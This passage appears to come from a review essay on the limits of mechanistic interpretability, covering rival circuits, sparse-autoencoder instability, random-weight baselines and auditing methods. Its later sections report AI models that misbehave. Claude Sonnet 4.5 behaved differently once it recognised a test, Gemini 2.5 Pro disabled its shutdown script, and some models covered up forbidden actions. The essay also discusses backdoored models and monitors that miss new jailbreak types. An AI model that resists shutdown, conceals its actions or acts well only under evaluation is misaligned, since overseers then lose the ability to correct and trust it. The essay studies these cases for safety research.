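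Having many decompositions that fit one model is a different problem from having many models that fit the same data. When Breiman removed a few training cases, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error. Two such trees make different predictions for some people, so new cases can show which predicts better. Rival decompositions all describe one model, whose output for every input is already settled, so outcomes in the world can't show which decomposition is better. To distinguish between them, a researcher has to run the model on more inputs or change something inside it.

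*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a version of the two-component model. The input is 0 or 1, A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B, because they are the same size and swapping the names A and B leaves the model unchanged. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the model output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both remains. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish the candidate circuits.

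### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Méloux and colleagues counted the candidate decompositions in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which outputs yes when exactly one input is yes. They tried two strategies that researchers also use on larger models.

The first strategy starts by running every possible subnetwork alone to find circuits that compute XOR perfectly. This search found 85 circuits. The next step is to look for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

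The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. One way to compute XOR is to work out "at least one" and "not both", and output yes if both are true. The test is an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run into another:

1. With inputs no and no, "at least one" is false, so the algorithm outputs no.
2. With inputs yes and no, "at least one" is true.
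3. Copying that "true" into the first run makes the algorithm output yes, because "not both" was already true there.
4. If a neuron represents "at least one", copying its activation between the same two runs should make the network output yes as well.

With only two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of assigning steps to neurons passed every such test.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Networks with two neurons per hidden layer had a median of 38 explanations with the first strategy and 8 with the second. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment of an algorithm to neurons, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

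These totals exaggerate the disagreement. In one network whose assignments the paper lists, the same neuron stands for "not both" in one formula and "both" in another, which differ only in that yes and no are switched. But the list also contains a real conflict, because either of two first-layer neurons can serve as "at least one".

XOR is also an easy test to pass, because apart from added noise it has only four possible inputs. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But in a larger network with the more realistic task of telling handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

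### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The argument uses the subset-sum problem. Given the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14, both 3 + 14 and 3 + 5 + 9 equal 17. A large model has so many connections that some very different subsets will add up to nearly the same scores for the next token, and a small difference in scores rarely changes which token scores highest. This shows that such circuits exist, but not that the usual search methods would find them.

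*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative circuits among the neurons a researcher would report. It tested every subset of those neurons in pretrained models from three families as the models answered ordinary questions. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

The result also depends on the examples and on the size of the parts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP layers, changed little across inputs but also differed little between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied from input to input.

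Sometimes a model does use several circuits for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2 7B has parallel pathways that all generate the answer while the model reasons step by step.

### Learned features depend on the seed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a model had one true list of features and SAEs could find it, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

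An algorithm then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less). Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

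The unshared features had lower interpretability scores on average, but some had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss interpretable features that would have appeared with another seed.

The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the SAEs got larger. It was higher for older SAEs without TopK, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap for some small ones. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the loss having many local optima where training can stop. Their explanation doesn't settle whether there is a single best dictionary that training fails to find.

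In some cases, though, even perfect training couldn't show which decomposition is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### Larger dictionaries split and recombine features

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features can have a feature for each combination, so it needs only one, "blue square". The second description is sparser, so the sparsity requirement favours it, although it contains no new information.

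Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use this example to explain what happens as SAEs grow. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had supplied something the smaller SAE lacked, as a feature for the phrase "make sure" did. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature duplicated what was already there. Some of these duplicates were narrower versions of one feature in the smaller SAE, and others resembled several of its features.

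"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the features of large sparse autoencoders (SAEs) combine simpler ones. It trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE described each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler features. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the simpler features, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

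The simpler features explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully account for "Einstein". But neither list of features is clearly the one the model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying lists of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes checking an interpretability method by running it on a neural network with random weights to see whether it still produces an explanation. The title refers to a similar check from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many spots that some were bound to seem responsive by chance.

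Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to copies whose weights they had randomised. A language model described a sample of features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether someone had correctly marked the words that activate the feature. In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, especially for the larger models.

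This is probably because a random network still preserves some of the structure of its input. If the word "percent" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, it produces similar activations each time, and an SAE can find a good "percent" feature. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell to about chance.

The features of random networks were simpler, mostly responding to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models covered a wider range. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE's features reflect anything the model learned. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

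*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher scores the explanation of the trained network, repeats the analysis on random networks, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{random networks tested}}$$

With 100 random networks, $p$ is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if at most four of them match the trained one.

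One experiment used linear probes on BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of the model. A second experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, so much of the geographic information was present before any layer processed the names. But the last layers of the trained model clearly beat random layers that used the same embeddings, so training had added something there.

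The paper's broader proposal is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. A researcher should state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. For an explanation $e$, the average error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(\text{the model's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question such as "what would the output be if this neuron were off?" and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them.

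Testing a method on random networks can reveal whether it would find an explanation in any network, but the test can't help us choose between the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B.

### When any algorithm fits any network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a demanding standard, meant to prevent "just-so" stories about networks. By this standard, a network implements an algorithm if we can translate its activations into the algorithm's variables so that corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects. The interchange interventions on the XOR network test for this correspondence.

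A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform a layer's activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, and use some of the resulting numbers to represent the variable. They usually allow only rotations or similar linear functions, although the definition doesn't require the function to be linear.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the standard rules out almost nothing if alignment maps are unrestricted. If a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that also solves it, some alignment map matches the two perfectly. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

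The proof works because activations that lose no information about the input identify it exactly. An alignment map can therefore act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, looks up the value the algorithm would have at that step, and converts any swapped value back into activations that produce the required output. The algorithm's values then come from the map, which uses the network's activations for little more than identifying the input.

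The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task of choosing the right name, using an algorithm that checks the order in which the two names appear. When the maps were flexible, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of new tests, although they couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the match improved as the model learned the task and was nearly perfect only after full training. On another task, which involved comparing pairs of inputs, flexible maps matched one of three algorithms only about half the time, probably because the maps were too small.

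*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that the standard is trivial only if every map is allowed. The philosopher John Searle raised a similar problem for physical objects, saying that the wall behind him was running a word processor if its molecules were suitably matched to the program's steps. The usual answer is that not every matching counts. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this, since linear maps did distinguish trained networks from random ones.

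But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. According to the 2025 reply, no variable in a pretrained language model was known to need a non-linear map, though the reply cites small networks that store sequences non-linearly. Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features* (2026), linear maps more flexible than rotations could link unrelated features, making the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

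### Does it matter if there are several?

Physicists can describe a pendulum with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions, so they can keep using both. Méloux and colleagues use this comparison to suggest that several explanations of a model may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control it. For example, an SAE with separate "blue" and "square" features is better for finding everything blue, while one with a single "blue square" feature gives a shorter description of each picture.

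Both lists can be accurate and useful, but they can't both be the one set of features the model uses. Anyone who claims to have found that set needs evidence that rules out the other lists. Simplicity alone won't identify it, because Méloux and colleagues still found many candidates when they considered only the sparsest circuits.

Some competing decompositions also imply different results if someone changes the model, as the circuits with only A and only B do. An experiment can then show which decomposition is wrong, so the choice between them isn't a matter of convenience.

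The choice matters even more when people rely on an explanation they can't check. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers circuits that a company files with a regulator. It varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits weren't functionally interchangeable. A company could therefore run several reasonable analyses and file the most reassuring circuit. The regulator would need to see the others to know how much the result depended on the choice of analysis.

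## Does a partial account tell us what the model will do?

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon argued that a system has to be *nearly decomposable*, with strong links inside each part and weak links between parts, for people to understand it by studying its parts separately.

His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, where thin partitions split each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat flows between cubicles in the same room at rate $w$, and between cubicles in different rooms at a much lower rate $e$. The temperature of the first cubicle then changes by

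$$\frac{dT_1}{dt} = w(T_2 - T_1) + e(T_3 - T_1) + e(T_4 - T_1)$$

Here $T_2$ is the temperature in the neighbouring cubicle, and $T_3$ and $T_4$ are the temperatures of the two cubicles in the other room. The other cubicles follow the same rule. Combining the equations shows that the gap between neighbours shrinks at rate $2(w+e)$, and the gap between the rooms' averages at rate $4e$. If $w$ is 1 per hour and $e$ is 0.01, the first gap halves every 21 minutes and the second every 17 hours.

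For the first half hour or so, we can predict a cubicle's temperature quite well while ignoring the other room. Over several days the other room matters, but only through its average temperature, because $T_3$ and $T_4$ enter the equation only as a sum. If $e$ equals $w$, both gaps shrink at the same rate, and thinking in terms of rooms no longer helps.

The trees in a trained forest don't affect each other, so the forest's score meets Simon's condition perfectly. But we still can't infer much about the score from one tree when there are hundreds of others. Weak links let people study parts separately, but they don't reduce the number of parts.

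In a transformer, each layer reads the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, so nothing in the design keeps the links between parts weak. Training might produce weak links, but the evidence is mixed. The quotation-mark circuit in OpenAI's sparse model still works when the rest of the network is fixed at average values, so its 41 links to the rest must be weak for that task. In self-repair, later layers change what they do when an earlier one is missing, which is evidence of stronger links.

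### A chip with every part in view

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard methods from brain research on a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and could record all 3,510 transistors without error and remove any of them.

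Removing transistors one at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 transistors mattered for only one or two of the games. The chip's transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as adders, and a game fails if it uses the circuit that the missing transistor belonged to. A researcher who treated the chip as a brain might wrongly announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other analyses were similarly misleading. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function was unrelated to brightness.

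Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. They already had all the data, so more wouldn't have helped.

A common reply to Jonas and Kording is that they studied the wrong units. Engineers understand the chip through its registers, arithmetic unit and instruction decoder, and removing one of those would have had effects that made sense. That is true of the chip, which is nearly decomposable at that level. However, nobody gave Jonas and Kording a list of the units, and their attempts to find the units from the data failed. Researchers who study language models are in the same position, which is why they disagree about whether the right units are neurons, learned features or subcomponents.

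Testing a prediction would have exposed the mistake without a list of units. If a transistor is only for Donkey Kong, removing it shouldn't affect any other program. A fourth game that used the same circuit would have failed without the transistor, which would have shown that the label was wrong.

### Accounts that stop working on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. One task was to close nested brackets correctly. After training a model, they simplified its internal representations, either by keeping only the directions of greatest variation or by sorting the representations into clusters and replacing each representation with its cluster's centre. Researchers often use such simplifications to see what a model is doing.

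The simplified models matched the originals closely on sequences like those in training, but less well on sequences with new structures, such as deeper nesting. In some tests the simplified version failed on new sequences that the original handled. In others it did better than the original, which is also a failure if the aim is to predict the original's mistakes. The 26-head name circuit likewise gave the right name in sentences that GPT-2 small got wrong.

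Suppose a model computes $x_1 + x_2$, and in the familiar data $x_1$ has a variance of 1 and $x_2$ has a variance of 0.01. An account that leaves out $x_2$ explains 99% of the variance, but that figure depends on the data as well as the model. On a new input where $x_2$ is 3, the same account is wrong by 3, which is three times the typical size of the familiar outputs.

### Using proofs to grade explanations

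*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) judges an explanation by what it allows someone to prove, rather than by testing it on more examples. It studies small transformers that output the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by running the model on every input, but that proof is very long and requires no understanding of the model.

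An explanation makes a shorter proof possible. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. A proof can therefore check how much the model attends to each number compared with the others, and how reliably it copies that number, without going through every list. The length of one such proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values, and 64³ is only 262,144.

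The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. If the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to use the worst case for the omitted part, which weakens the guarantee. The proof's length measures how much the explanation simplifies the model, and the strength of the guarantee measures how faithful the explanation is. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees.

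This standard also avoids the problem of rival decompositions. If two accounts of a model both lead to valid proofs, both guarantees hold, and nobody has to decide which account is true.

The main obstacle was the many small errors with no pattern anyone could describe. Suppose an explanation omits 100 terms, each of which shifts the result up or down by 0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the directions are random, the omitted terms overturn the answer about once in 3.5 million inputs. But a proof that doesn't use the directions has to allow for a total shift of 1, so it can't guarantee the answer for any input. The explanation may therefore predict the model almost perfectly and still be useless for a proof.

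### Rare behaviour and the choice of data

An average can also hide a behaviour that matters. Tigges and colleagues measured a 2.9% rise in loss after switching off weak activations, which is 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.0. Suppose a model has a dangerous response that affects one token in a million, and an account of the model misses it, making each of those tokens 22,000 times less likely than the model does. This adds 10 to the loss on each such token but only 0.00001 to the average, so it would take 5,800 such omissions to raise the average by 0.058.

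We can't rule out from this figure that the missing 2.9% contains something dangerous, though the figure isn't evidence that it does. Testing on random text doesn't help much, because we would need about three million tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing the response once.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They say that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation keeps the rules but leaves out those cases, where the risks often are.

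In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. When they used a different dataset, other kinds of sentences activated it most.

The same worry motivates the November 2026 reply to Goodfire by testingthewaters, who points out that Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse engineer transformers in 2021 because people keep discovering unexpected behaviours long after training. An explanation that works on ordinary text therefore hasn't yet done what the field wanted it to do. testingthewaters suggests testing explanations on texts such as strings known to make models behave oddly, and the system prompts and constitutions that developers write for their models.

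The post contains no experiments, so neurons may be just as readable on those texts. But a model's interpretability score depends on both the model and the dataset, so comparing two models or methods makes sense only if the data are the same.

### Where partial accounts have helped

The best results so far come from auditing, in which a researcher looks for problems in a model without knowing in advance what they are.

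Shone and Dunlap audited open models that had been finetuned, or trained further for a particular purpose. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. They compared every neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They found neurons behind the trained behaviour this way, and the comparison helped an auditor work out what the behaviour was.

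They didn't need to explain the whole model because finetuning left most of it unchanged. They also found that finetuning reuses what neurons already did, so a description of a neuron in the original model remains useful. However, the method needs a copy of the original model. Models that researchers have trained to misbehave in one way may also be easier to audit than models whose problems come from ordinary training.

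The same neurons did less well at detecting harmful text. They generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because neurons need no labels, they are more useful when nobody has examples of the problem yet. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at "unlearning", training that is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Afterwards, the models scored lower on questions about cyberattacks, but most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, often through something like a backdoor. Anyone who relied on the lower score would underestimate what the model could do if someone found a way around the block.

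OpenAI has a similar method for comparing two versions of a model using SAE features. It first picks the features whose activations differ most between the versions, then steers the model with each one to see whether it produces the unexpected behaviour. Steering with every feature would take too much compute, so the method can miss a feature that causes the behaviour but whose activations differ only slightly.

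Other successful audits didn't decompose the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about ordinary use. When they subtracted that difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. This method used a single pair of prompts and worked better than SAEs, even though nobody knew how the model recognised the tests.

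In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. On an auditing benchmark, AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it. However, the training rewards descriptions for letting the second copy rebuild the activation, not for being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the tool can invent thoughts, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

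### How complete does an account need to be?

The answer depends on what people want the account for.

Debugging requires the least understanding of a model, because the researcher already knows what went wrong and can check an explanation by changing the supposed cause. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals. But fixing one cause reveals little about others. The researchers in the pneumonia project could correct the asthma pattern, but they still distrusted the network because of errors they hadn't found.

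A monitor can detect a behaviour without any account of the mechanism, because it only needs a signal that accompanies the behaviour. The monitor's coverage matters more. Suppose it catches 99% of the known kinds of jailbreak and none of a new kind. If one attempt in ten is of the new kind, the monitor catches about 89% of all attempts, but tests on the known kinds will still show 99%.

Prediction is harder because an account has to include everything that affects the output on the inputs in question, even components that rarely matter on familiar inputs. Errors also add up when a model acts over many steps. If an account correctly predicts 99% of an agent's steps, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a sequence of 100 steps entirely right only 37% of the time. Some steps also depend on what websites, programs or people send back, which an account of the model alone can't supply. For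 a long task, running the agent in a safe copy of its environment may be the quickest way to find out what it will do.

The most demanding use is assurance, which means having good reason to believe that a model won't do a certain thing on any input it is likely to receive. For this use, an account can leave parts of the model unexplained only if it also bounds what those parts could do, as the proofs by Gross and colleagues do for very small models. Otherwise those parts could produce the behaviour.

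Nanda once thought that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The argument was that a deceptive model could easily produce the right outputs, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he no longer accepts this argument, because interpretability methods are themselves unreliable. He still recommends them as one layer of defence among several.

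### Should researchers still aim for the whole?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think trying to explain networks from the bottom up was misguided from the start. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a person neuron by neuron. A large model takes up terabytes, so they doubt that its behaviour could be reduced to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If it could, they argue, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, and they want funders to spend much less on research on individual neurons and circuits.

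Their argument about size is strong against a short explanation of the whole model, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which needn't describe the rest. Their preferred methods also have the problem of unusual cases, since a direction that represents honesty in one dataset may not do so in another. They described the returns on interpretability as "roughly nonexistent" in May 2025, before the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Those audits support part of their case, though, because the tools that worked used patterns across the whole activation rather than individual parts.

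Google DeepMind's team came to a milder conclusion in December 2025. It thought near-complete reverse engineering was far out of reach, partly because of superposition, self-repair, persistent SAE errors, the cost of readable models and the growing complexity of agents. The team now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first and judges its work by results on a measurable task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda said that none of the work towards near-complete understanding had helped suppress Sonnet's awareness of being tested. But the team didn't call for others to stop pursuing such understanding, and it couldn't rule out that they would succeed with more time.

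*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that judging interpretability by such tasks gradually displaces the goal of understanding. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, and researchers keep using them only if they score higher, whether or not they explain anything. A reader commenting on the DeepMind post pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be used. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks the field already has plenty who do.

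The change at Anthropic is due in large part to what newer models do. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems in future. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those actions.

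Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for deployed models, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Using them this way is reasonable for detection, since an imperfect monitor can still catch things that others miss, but it falls well short of assuring us what a model will do.

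*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still worked on the larger goal of reverse engineering, compared with 30 to 60 on the pragmatic approach. Barez and colleagues treat the two as separate research directions with different trade-offs. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

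Cammarata makes the most optimistic recent case. He calls his improved version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. If most neurons in language models are as readable as he says, one of DeepMind's reasons for giving up on full decomposition becomes much weaker, and AI agents could do far more of the work than people could in 2025. The other reasons would remain. Later layers could still compensate for a missing part, and the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested were least precise for weak activations. Cammarata's claim about InceptionV1 would be easier to assess if someone used his account to predict how the model misclassifies unfamiliar pictures, then ran the model to check those predictions.
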